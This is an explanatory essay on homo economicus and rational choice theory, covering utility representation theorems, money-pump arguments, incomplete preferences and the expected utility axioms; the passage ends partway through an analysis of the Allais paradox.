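# Homo economicus as a model of a rational agent: utility, wealth, knowledge, computation and causation

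## The economic agent and where it came from

*Homo economicus*, or economic man, is the model agent of economics and decision theory. It ranks all its options by one fixed, consistent standard and chooses the highest. When an option's outcome is uncertain, it weighs each possible outcome by its probability. Traditionally the standard is the agent's own wealth, though the mathematics works just as well with any other. Economists first used the agent to reason about prices, wages and rents, and they and other social scientists have since applied it to crime, voting and education, as the economist Carlos Rodriguez-Sickert notes in *Homo economicus* (2009).

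Economists built homo economicus in stages, and several of them said plainly that human beings are not like it. They began with the desire for wealth in the 1830s and added a calculus of pleasure some decades later. Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto removed the motives altogether. Many objections to homo economicus apply to only one of these versions.

### Mill's wealth-seeker

Writers reasoned about self-interested people long before anyone made it a method. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that without a sovereign such people would be in a war of all against all, and Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and the baker's regard for their own interest. Smith was not defining an agent, and his book on moral sentiments opens with the pleasure people take in the happiness of others.

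For the rest of the nineteenth century, economists quoted an essay on method that John Stuart Mill first published in 1836 and reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844). In it, Mill says that political economy, the older name for economics, deals with man only as "a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will get it. By wealth he meant any useful or agreeable thing that people cannot have in unlimited quantity without labour, so money is only part of it. He left out every other motive except the dislike of work and the wish to enjoy expensive things now. He kept these two because they constantly hold back the pursuit of wealth, while other desires conflict with it only occasionally.

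Mill knew that people did not fit the definition, and wrote that no political economist was "ever so absurd" as to think they did. He argued that when several causes combine to produce an effect, we can predict the effect only by studying each cause separately and then combining the results. Before astronomers could explain a planet's orbit, they had to know the laws of both the force that pulls it inward and the force that carries it along its tangent. Geometers likewise reason about a line with length but no breadth, though nobody has ever drawn one.

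The economist picks out the parts of life in which wealth is the main and acknowledged aim, works out what people would do if it were their only aim, and then corrects the answer for their other motives. Mill thought that without this correction the conclusions hold only for an imaginary case. He also thought there was no alternative to this method, since nobody can test forms of government or national policies on a small scale in a laboratory. That argument is weaker now, because economists run many experiments on individual choice, though they still cannot rerun a national policy.

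Persky (1995), in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, finds that Mill's agent desires leisure, luxury and sexual relations as well as money. Readers have often taken the agent for something cruder, and early critics attacked it for caring only about piling up money.

### The critics supply a name

Mill never used the phrase "economic man", but the American economist Francis Amasa Walker did in an 1874 book review, mildly complaining that Mill's later writings included motives that Mill's own definition had excluded. In 1878 the French Catholic economist Claudio Jannet used the Latin form in a harsher criticism, saying that this "homo economicus", like Rousseau's natural man, had never existed. This is the earliest use of the Latin that historians have found, though there may well be an earlier one. Persky had traced it to Pareto in 1906, though Pareto himself credited the mathematician Vito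 Volterra. *Requiem for Homo Economicus* (O'Boyle, 2007) then traced it to an 1889 textbook by another Italian, Maffeo Pantaleoni.

The critics complained that the abstraction left out too much. Jannet objected that it omitted the family, custom, national life and any sense of right, and he wanted economists to observe families instead of isolated individuals. Mill had a reply to this, since his method was to leave things out and he had said how to put them back. The critics also complained that economic man was selfish. Adolf Held, the secretary of an association of German social reformers, attacked the premise that egoism alone governs economic action, and the Irish economist John Kells Ingram called economic man a "money-making animal".

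The critics added selfishness to Mill's definition, which covers what people pursue but leaves open whom they pursue it for. A man may want a larger income to feed his children or endow a hospital, and the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall observed in 1885 that the typical hard-working saver saves chiefly for others. Yet the charge of selfishness has persisted, and even Rodriguez-Sickert, who otherwise carefully separates selfishness from rationality, describes Mill's original abstraction as selfish.

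### From pleasure machine to choice machine

The next generation of theorists adopted the critics' caricature as the central figure of economics. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest", and he pictured man as a pleasure machine. Much of the appeal was mathematical. If each person seeks the greatest pleasure available, economics becomes a set of problems about maxima, which physicists already knew how to handle. Edgeworth argued that such problems often need no exact figures, since it can be enough to know that each further unit of a good gives less pleasure than the one before. But he did not think that real people were pure egoists. On the same page as his first principle, he allowed that an actual person might count the happiness of others at some fraction of his own.

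Pantaleoni went further and argued that homo economicus was real, or soon would be. He reasoned that natural selection removes creatures that take pleasure in what harms them, so in the long run pursuing pleasure must coincide with preserving life. He considered hermits, altruists and people who prefer lower pay "anti-economic" and thought they were dying out.

Pareto objected to this in a letter to Pantaleoni in 1891. He argued that when the theory and the facts disagreed, the economist should revise the theory rather than blame the people. In *The New Theories of Economics* (1897), he compared pure economics to the mechanics of a body falling in a vacuum. To describe a feather falling in the wind, one starts with that simple case, adds air resistance, and improves the approximation in stages, checking the deductions against observation at each stage. For example, consumers buy less of a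 good when its price rises, and Pareto would have rejected equations that implied otherwise.

By the time of his *Summary of Some Chapters of a New Treatise on Pure Economics* (1900), Pareto had decided that economists could do without the concept of pleasure too. If an ascetic prefers ten strokes of the whip to a good dinner, Edgeworth's approach requires the economist to assume that the whip gives him more pleasure. Pareto needed only the fact that the man chooses the whip, and does so consistently. His homo economicus only had to make choices in this way, so the ascetic, whom Pantaleoni had expected to die out, counted as one.

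### The vocabulary, and one small decision

The agent in a modern textbook is a close descendant of Pareto's. An *option* is anything the agent can choose, and an *outcome* is what it ends up with. The agent's *preference relation* ranks options two at a time. For any options A and B, it specifies whether the agent considers A at least as good as B. If the agent considers each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent between them. A *utility function* assigns a real number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

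A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its *expected utility* is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

EU = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + … + pₙ × u(Oₙ)

Economists can also use lotteries to assign the utility numbers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. If she is indifferent between going to Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has the same utility as the lottery, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up.

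In most decisions nobody hands the agent a list of probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954 by dividing a decision into *acts*, which are what the agent can do, *states*, which are the facts that it is uncertain about and cannot control, and outcomes, which result from the act and the state together. The probabilities then measure the agent's own confidence in each state. With some illustrative numbers, the Encyclopedia's case of a walk in doubtful weather looks like this:

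| Act | No rain (probability 0.6) | Rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable walk: 10 | miserable wet walk: 0 |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable walk: 7 | comfortable walk: 7 |

The expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 without the umbrella and 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7 with it, so the agent takes the umbrella. If the chance of rain were p, the expected utility without the umbrella would be 10 × (1 − p), which exceeds 7 only when p is below 0.3.

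The agent's choice depends on how far apart the scores of the three outcomes are, as well as on their order. If the 10 were changed to 20, the order would stay the same, but going without the umbrella would score 12 and win. The 7 means that the agent is indifferent between the dry walk with the umbrella and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best walk and a 0.3 chance of the worst. When the chance of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home is exactly that lottery, so the agent's choice flips at that point.

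### Six assumptions that travel together

When people argue about homo economicus they commonly have in mind an agent with all of the following features:

- It measures everything it cares about on one scale.
- It maximises expected utility.
- Its utility rises with its own wealth.
- It knows its decision problem completely: the acts, the states, and the outcome of each act in each state.
- It computes at no cost, however long the calculation.
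- It keeps no explicit account of what causes what.

In the formal theory, theorists derive the single scale and the maximisation of expected utility from axioms about preference, such as the requirement that an agent who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. This makes both ideas precise, but they are still open to dispute. The philosopher Benedetto Croce, a contemporary of Pareto, imagined economic man with his possible actions marked 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, and asked whether the scale might be an illusion.

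Economists usually apply the model to people pursuing wealth, but the model doesn't require this. The umbrella calculation doesn't involve money, and it would be the same for a walker who only wanted to keep a borrowed coat dry for its owner. Economists have a reason for the habit, though. Rodriguez-Sickert points out that a theory that allows any preferences can accommodate any behaviour, because one can always invent something the person was maximising. To get predictions that could fail, economists add hypotheses about the content of preferences: that people care about their own payoffs, that their tastes are stable, and that their tastes do not depend on the institutions around them.

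Such additions can be false of people who are perfectly consistent. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. In a 2002 study, the economists James Andreoni and John Miller varied the price of giving in this game. Most subjects' choices passed a standard test for consistent maximisation, including those of many who gave money away.

No axiom mentions complete knowledge, but Savage's framework assumes it before the first axiom. Savage's agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones, such as an act that yields a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. The agent must therefore already know all the possible states and outcomes. It can be ignorant only of which state is the actual one.

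The axioms constrain the finished ranking but don't account for the work of computing it. An economist who applies the theory to someone choosing a pension therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that the person could do the calculations. Pareto had noticed this difficulty by 1891. He doubted that people in a market could work out their utilities before each exchange, and thought that they acted more from habit.

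The calculation also leaves out causes. Whoever draws up the umbrella table has already decided that carrying an umbrella keeps the walker dry and doesn't affect the weather. The calculation uses only the finished table, which doesn't record why each outcome is in its cell. In Savage's framework, this is safe as long as the agent can't control the states.

### Describing, predicting and judging

Economists and philosophers use this agent in three ways, and evidence bears on each differently. Some, like Pantaleoni, use it to describe how people think and what they want. Others, most famously the twentieth-century economist Milton Friedman, use it to make predictions. On this view, people need not calculate anything, as long as prices and quantities come out roughly as if they did. Mill is closer to this second group, except that he expected the economist to correct the prediction for other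 motives. Decision theorists mostly use the agent as a standard of rationality. They ask what conditions a person's preferences ought to meet, whether or not anyone meets them.

If the model is a description, a walker who has exactly the beliefs and utilities in the table but leaves the umbrella at home is a counterexample. If it is a device for predicting umbrella sales, she matters only when enough other people err in the same direction. If it is a standard, she has made a mistake, which doesn't count against the model. Challenging the standard would require a person who breaks the rule and still seems reasonable after thinking it over.

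Confusing these uses leads to mistakes about selfishness. When people give money to strangers in the dictator game, their giving is evidence against the self-interested agent as a description of human beings, but not evidence that they are irrational, because the standard requires consistency, regardless of whose welfare they care about. The economist Amartya Sen made this complaint in 1977 about colleagues who treated moral motives as failures of reasoning.

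## One number for everything the agent values

Croce suspected that the numbers assigned to economic man's options might be an illusion. Mathematicians and economists have since worked out when numbers can represent a ranking. One condition, *completeness*, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Another, *transitivity*, requires that if the agent considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they also consider A at least as good as C.

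When there are finitely many options, these two conditions are enough. We can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. Someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam then scores them 3, 2 and 1. If the agent considers A at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's. If the agent does not consider A at least as good as B, then by completeness it prefers B. B's score then includes every option that A's score includes, plus B itself, so B's score is higher. In both cases, the scores are in the same order as the preferences.

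A ranking that is incomplete or intransitive can't match any assignment of numbers, because the order of numbers is complete and transitive. Theorists call this kind of proof a *representation theorem* because it identifies which preferences numbers can represent.

### When the options form a continuum

With infinitely many options, a ranking can be complete and transitive and still have no utility function. The standard example is a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. An agent with such a ranking might choose among bundles containing any amount of bread up to one kilogram and any amount of wine up to one litre. It always prefers the bundle with more bread, and if the bread is equal, it prefers the one with more wine.

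Suppose this agent had a utility function. At each level of bread, the bundle with a full litre of wine would have a higher utility than the bundle with none, and we could pick a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers, in the gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different levels of bread can't overlap, because the agent prefers any bundle with more bread to any bundle with less, so each level would have a different rational number. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more levels of bread between zero and one kilogram than there are rational numbers, so the utility function can't exist.

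The ranking lacks *continuity*, which requires that if the agent prefers one bundle to another, it also prefers any bundle close enough to the first to any bundle close enough to the second. Our agent prefers half a kilogram of bread with a litre of wine to half a kilogram of bread alone, but adding any amount of bread to the second bundle, however small, reverses the preference. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of goods always have a continuous utility function.

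Lexicographic preferences aren't obviously foolish. Someone who thinks that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever else is at stake ranks acts in this way. Some lexicographic preferences also have a utility function. If the baker sells only whole loaves, then twice the number of loaves plus the number of litres represents the ranking, since a litre of wine can never make up for a loaf. If the agent gives absolute priority to something that varies continuously, it can still order its options without contradiction, but it needs two numbers for each of them.

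### What the numbers mean

A utility function that records only the order of the options is *ordinal*. The scores 3, 2 and 1 for the three holidays could just as well be 900, 2 and −6. Saying that an agent maximises ordinal utility means only that it chooses whatever it ranks highest.

Ordinal utilities aren't enough for choosing between lotteries, where, as with the umbrella, the distances between the scores matter as well as their order.

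The numbers also cannot be used to compare how strongly different people value an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers may both rank Cardiff first, even though one considers it a dream come true and the other considers it the least bad choice.

### The money pump

Most people accept transitivity as soon as they hear it, but it has critics. A buyer might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, because a different feature stands out in each pair. Philosophers such as Larry Temkin have argued that in cases like this the three judgments need not be transitive. John Broome replies that how desirable a fully described car is doesn't depend on which car we compare it with.

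The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. Because of the prestige, she prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the difference in pay between those two is large. The dean, who knows her preferences, charges her $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 more to swap that for the associate one, and another $20 to swap that for the full one. She ends up with the contract she started with and is $60 poorer.

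Gustafsson needs three premises to conclude that her preferences are irrational. First, if she prefers one contract to another, there is some sum, perhaps tiny, that she would pay to get it. Second, it is irrational for her to pay knowingly for what she could have kept for free. Third, if her preferences would force her to do so in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if she never meets such a dean. Gustafsson defends the third premise by arguing that being rational shouldn't depend on luck. That premise suits an argument about the standard of rationality, but an economist who wants to predict behaviour would still have to ask how often such deans turn up.

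A professor with foresight would not go through all three of this particular dean's swaps. She would see that the second swap leads to the third, which would return her to her original contract with less money. She prefers the assistant professorship to that outcome, so she would make the first swap and stop.

Gustafsson's answer is to rearrange the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her alone with her full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship in exchange for it, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship. She can work out what to do by *backward induction*, which means starting from the last choice:

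1. At the last offer, she would choose the assistant professorship over the full one.
2. At the second offer, she is therefore really choosing between the associate and the assistant professorship, and would take the associate one.
3. At the first offer, she is therefore really choosing between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship. She prefers the full one by more than $20, so she pays.

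She could have kept her contract without paying by refusing three times. Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight worked only if the agent trusted her future rationality even after she had made an irrational choice. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this by making each recommended choice end the dealing, as here, so the agent has to trust her future rationality only at points she could reach by choosing rationally.

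We can also remove some cycles by describing the options more finely. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, prefers Rome to mountaineering, and prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have climbed. He seems reasonable, and the cycle disappears if we treat "staying at home as a coward" as a separate outcome. But if we could always split outcomes this way, no pattern of choices would violate transitivity. Gustafsson therefore allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference. The man's concern about cowardice passes this test. This restriction keeps transitivity from being empty, but the theory then needs a view about what people may reasonably care about, which a pure requirement of consistency was supposed to avoid.

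The classic money pump also applies only to cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who prefers three lumps to one. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent within the first two pairs, so her preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle of strict preference. An exploiter could offer her a cent for each swap from three lumps to two and from two to one, then charge her more than two cents to return to three. This works only if a cent is enough to make her prefer each swap, as it is when she is truly indifferent. Gustafsson's full case for transitivity therefore relies on completeness, which rules out the possibility that she can't compare the cups.

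### Options that the agent can't rank

Suppose someone is choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, and after careful thought prefers neither. To test whether she is indifferent, we raise the lawyer's salary slightly. She prefers law with the raise to law without it, so if she had been indifferent between the two careers, she would now prefer law. But many people in her position would still be undecided. If she is too, then she was not indifferent, and her ranking has a *preferential gap*: she considers neither career at least as good as the other. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument.

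An agent who cared only about money could never be in this position, because any two sums are either equal or one is larger. The problem arises when the agent cares about things of different kinds. An investor can plausibly rank any two portfolios, but it is harder to accept that a rational person must be able to rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people reach the age of sixty.

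John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built modern expected utility theory in the 1940s, also questioned whether it was "appropriate or even convenient" to treat completeness as valid. The mathematician Robert Aumann developed a parallel theory without this axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought none of their axioms described people accurately, but he found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard of rationality.

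If economists define preference as whatever a person chooses, completeness holds automatically, because the woman must choose some career or do nothing. But a single choice can't distinguish a preference from an arbitrary pick, and a series of choices can reveal a gap in her preferences. If she gives up law for the clarinet, she doesn't strictly prefer law. If she then refuses to give up the clarinet for law with a raise, she wasn't indifferent either. An economist could still insist that she preferred the clarinet all along, but would have to withdraw this if she sometimes chose law over the clarinet in the same circumstances.

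Perhaps she hasn't finished thinking. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them. Similarly, a calculator can find any sum we ask for without storing every sum. On this view, completeness doesn't require anyone to have already formed an opinion on every pair of careers. Her preferences have a gap only if she would still rank neither career at least as high as the other after comparing them.

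In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), Martin van Hees, Akshath Jitendranath and Roland Iwan Luttens show that the small-improvement argument is one of three variants with the same conclusion, and they derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that these arguments need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if the underlying ranking is complete. The career example shows how completeness can cause the problem. The woman's three answers are consistent if her ranking has a gap. If her ranking were complete, the clarinet would have to be at least as good as law with the raise, which she prefers to law alone. By transitivity she would then prefer the clarinet to law alone, which she doesn't.

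### A set of utility functions

A single number can't represent a gap in an agent's preferences, but a set of utility functions can. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok represented incomplete preferences over lotteries this way. The agent considers x at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set, and strictly prefers x if at least one of them also ranks x higher. If one function ranks x higher and another ranks y higher, there is a gap, and the agent neither prefers one lottery nor is indifferent between them.

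For the two careers, two functions are enough. The first puts more weight on income and the second on music. The numbers are illustrative:

| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 |
| Law with a small raise | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Law with an enormous raise | 14 | 7.5 |
| Clarinet | 5 | 7 |

One function ranks law above the clarinet and the other ranks the clarinet above law, so the woman prefers neither. Both rank law with the small raise above law alone, so she prefers law with the raise. But the small raise doesn't change how either function ranks law against the clarinet, so she still prefers neither of those. With the enormous raise, both functions rank law above the clarinet, so she prefers law.

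She could turn these into a complete ranking by weighting the first function by w and the second by 1 − w. Law then beats the clarinet exactly when w is above one half. At one half, both careers score 6 and she is indifferent, but the small raise takes law to 6.35 and breaks the tie. No single weight reproduces her original ranking, which left the clarinet unranked against law both with and without the raise. She ranks the careers like someone who hasn't settled on an exchange rate between income and music.

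Most decision theorists who give up completeness keep a weaker requirement, that the missing preferences could be added without violating the other conditions. The woman meets this requirement, since any weight between 0 and 1 would supply her missing preferences. The professor with her cycle of contracts doesn't, because adding preferences can't remove the cycle.

The same mathematics applies to groups. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that in some economic examples the decision maker consists of several agents, each with a utility function. If a household moves only when every member is willing, its preferences don't rank options on which its members disagree.

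Using a set of utility functions also has drawbacks. David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas, in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), prove that the usual conditions, without completeness, don't always guarantee that a suitable set exists. They do when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, which is always true if there are finitely many outcomes. For economists, the larger drawback is that a set makes less definite predictions. A single utility function picks out the best option, apart from ties, whereas a set may leave many options open.

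*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) calls the completeness axiom "highly artificial" but advises caution about dropping it. The paper represents incomplete preferences over acts by a family of utility functions, in a framework that also covers quantum uncertainty.

### Can an exploiter pump the undecided?

McCarthy and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the importance of allowing for incomplete preferences was "beyond dispute". Gustafsson disagreed in 2022, arguing that agents with such preferences are also open to exploitation.

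Suppose the woman has a job at a law firm, and someone offers to swap it for a place in an orchestra. She doesn't prefer the law job, so she may accept. He then offers to swap the orchestra place for the law job at slightly lower pay. She doesn't prefer the orchestra place to the lower-paid law job either, so she may accept again. She now has the law job at lower pay, when she could have kept it at full pay.

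Nothing in her preferences forces her to make either swap, though. The exploiter may also be left holding a law job that he didn't want. Gustafsson accepts that this pump is inconclusive, and designs another that he thinks does force her to pay. The exploiter makes up to four offers, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep the law career and pay $100.
2. Keep the law career and pay $200.
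3. Take the clarinet career and pay nothing.
4. Take the clarinet career and pay $100.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the law career and pays nothing. Gustafsson adds a rule of precaution, under which an agent should not continue if a permissible later choice could leave her with something worse than she can have now and none could leave her with something better.

At the fourth offer she has a gap between law and the clarinet less $100, so she may choose either. If she refuses the third offer, she could therefore end up with the clarinet less $100, which is worse than the free clarinet, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to the free clarinet. Under the rule, she must take the free clarinet. Her choice at the second offer is then between law less $200 and the free clarinet, and she may choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she could end up paying $200 instead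 of $100, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to law less $100, so she pays the $100.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid all such schemes by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-swap scheme, a woman who has given up law at full pay won't accept law with a pay cut. In the four-offer scheme, if she refuses to pay $100 for law, she won't pay $200 for it, and if she refuses the free clarinet career, she won't pay $100 for it. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to a free law career or a free clarinet career, so she has no reason to pay. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley and adds that Petersen formalized the reply in 2023, with a rule for sequences of choices that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money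 pumps.

Thornley also argued that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. If its strict preferences are transitive, Z is also worse than X. Both remaining options were then worse than X, so an agent that knew the offers and looked ahead wouldn't have turned X down. By contrast, if the professor with cyclic preferences resolved to refuse all three of the dean's offers, she would have to refuse a contract that she prefers at the last one.

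The dispute is about a premise Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Thornley's policy makes rationality depend on what the agent turned down earlier. Gustafsson concedes that if rationality required agents to stick to a plan whenever they don't prefer to deviate, his argument for completeness would fail. But he sees nothing irrational in deviating. When the woman reaches the fourth offer, she can no longer get the clarinet for free, and he considers that loss a sunk cost, like the price of a theatre ticket that one can no longer return. If she may rationally pay $100 for the clarinet at that point, his rule of precaution applies at the earlier offers.

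The comparison with sunk costs seems weak. People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they sit through a play because they have paid for the ticket, even though they would rather leave. The woman who follows Thornley's policy never does anything she would rather not do. She uses her memory only to settle choices that her preferences leave open. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* attacks Separability on similar grounds. Gustafsson can still say that the policy is optional, so an agent with gaps in its preferences may rationally ignore it and end up worse off. But that doesn't show that her preferences force her to lose money.

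Completeness could also be defended by arguing that the policy fills in the agent's missing preferences. Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to revise its preferences to escape a money pump, the original preferences were irrational. A woman who has turned down law does behave as if she prefers the clarinet to law with a pay cut. But she has not revised her preferences, because if offered a fresh choice between those two careers tomorrow, she could reasonably pick either.

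### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay about expected utility and artificial intelligence, makes a stronger claim than Gustafsson's. It says that a large family of "coherence theorems" all show that we can view an agent as having consistent utilities if it doesn't defeat its own aims. Thornley objected that no theorem establishes this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and of Savage, assume completeness and don't mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they need premises, such as Separability, that one can reasonably reject.

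In the essay's example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than if she had never traded. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with her trades, because she gave four apples per orange when buying oranges but accepted two and then three when selling them.

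This is a good reason to make any connected series of trades at consistent rates, but not to have a rate in mind beforehand or use the same one on every occasion. If Alice has no settled view about apples and oranges, she can keep her eight apples, or trade them for two oranges and stop, without wasting any fruit. The essay allows for some of this looseness in its example of a hospital administrator who funds every treatment that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000. If no treatment falls in between, his decisions fit a value of either $510,000 or $590,000 per life, and he need not have either figure in mind.

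## Maximising expected utility

A complete and transitive ranking of outcomes doesn't settle choices between lotteries, because those choices also depend on how far apart the outcomes are in utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that two more axioms determine these distances, and that an agent who satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

### The four axioms

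We can write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The axioms are:

1. *Completeness*, now for lotteries as well as outcomes.
2. *Transitivity*, likewise.
3. *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, there is some p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
4. *Independence*: for any C and any p above 0 and below 1, A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

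Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed that the agent cares only about the overall chance of each outcome. For example, the agent values a coin toss for a ticket that wins half the time the same as a one-in-four chance of the prize.

Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for $10. Many people deny this, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Someone who ranks not killing an innocent person above everything else also violates continuity, and will find it hard to act at all, because very many acts carry a tiny chance of killing someone. Gustafsson found no outright money pump against such preferences. The closest he came was an agent who would pay the same fixed sum to remove any risk of the worst outcome, however tiny. Some defenders of the precautionary principle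 accept this willingness to pay when the worst outcome is a climate catastrophe.

The argument for independence is that a person can win only one of a lottery's prizes. Butter may be worth more to someone who also has bread, because she eats them together. But if she wins A she doesn't get C, so it is hard to see why C should affect her preference between A and B.

### How the numbers are built

Continuity implies that for any outcome between the agent's best and worst, there is a lottery over those two that the agent finds exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. That chance is unique because independence implies that the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome. This is how Bangkok came to have a utility of 0.75 for the traveller who liked Cardiff best and Amsterdam least.

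Suppose she now gets a voucher with a 20% chance of Cardiff, a 60% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. By independence, we can replace Bangkok with the lottery that she finds equally good, and the new voucher will be as good to her as the old one. The new voucher contains only Cardiff and Amsterdam, and its chance of Cardiff is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65, which is also its expected utility. We can convert any lottery this way, and she prefers whichever gives the higher chance of Cardiff, so she ranks all lotteries by expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

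The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was the only arbitrary step. Suppose another function v also represents her preferences through its expected value. Since Bangkok is exactly as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff, v(Bangkok) must be 0.75 × v(Cardiff) + 0.25 × v(Amsterdam), which is again three quarters of the way up. In general,

v(O) = a × u(O) + b, where a is positive.

We can choose only the unit, a, and the zero point, b. Economists call such a utility function *cardinal*. Ratios of differences in utility are meaningful, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff whatever unit and zero point we choose. But calling one holiday twice as good as another is meaningless, because moving the zero point changes the ratio. Ratios of lengths are meaningful because we can choose inches or centimetres but not where zero is.

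### Why the agent need not calculate

*A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* explains that, in the standard approach, if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a theorist can describe the agent as if it were maximising expected utility. The agent doesn't prefer an act because its expected utility is higher.

Other rules fit the same preferences. Suppose we score each holiday as 2 to the power of its utility, so that Cardiff gets 2, Bangkok about 1.68 and Amsterdam 1. To evaluate a lottery, we raise each score to the power of its probability and multiply the results. The product is always 2 to the power of the expected utility, so this rule ranks lotteries in the same order as expected utility does. We therefore can't tell from the traveller's choices whether she adds, multiplies or does neither.

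This leaves a gap in the argument that rational people maximise expected utility. For the general case in which the agent supplies its own probabilities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the argument three premises: the axioms are requirements of rationality, anyone who obeys them can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, and anyone who can be so represented really is one. The theorem establishes only that the representation exists. The gap matters to a psychologist who wants to know how the traveller thinks, but not to an economist predicting which voucher she will take.

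An older argument for maximising expected utility is based on the long run. If someone takes the same gamble many times, the average utility per gamble will almost certainly be close to the expected utility, by the law of large numbers. But this doesn't justify maximising expected utility in choices people make only a few times, such as choosing a career or a spouse. The argument also requires that one gamble doesn't affect the next, whereas a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail. And it requires that the values of prizes add up, though winning $1 million ten times is not worth ten times as much as winning it once.

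### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. He used francs, and later experimenters converted the sums to dollars. It consists of two choices, which we can set out as prizes for a single draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
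| Gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10% chance | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer the sure million to the gamble, and also prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. They explain that risking a certain fortune would be foolish, but that when they will probably win nothing anyway, they may as well try for the larger prize.

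No utility function fits both preferences. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers the sure million to the gamble, then

u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.89 × u($1M) + 0.01 × u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1M) from both sides gives

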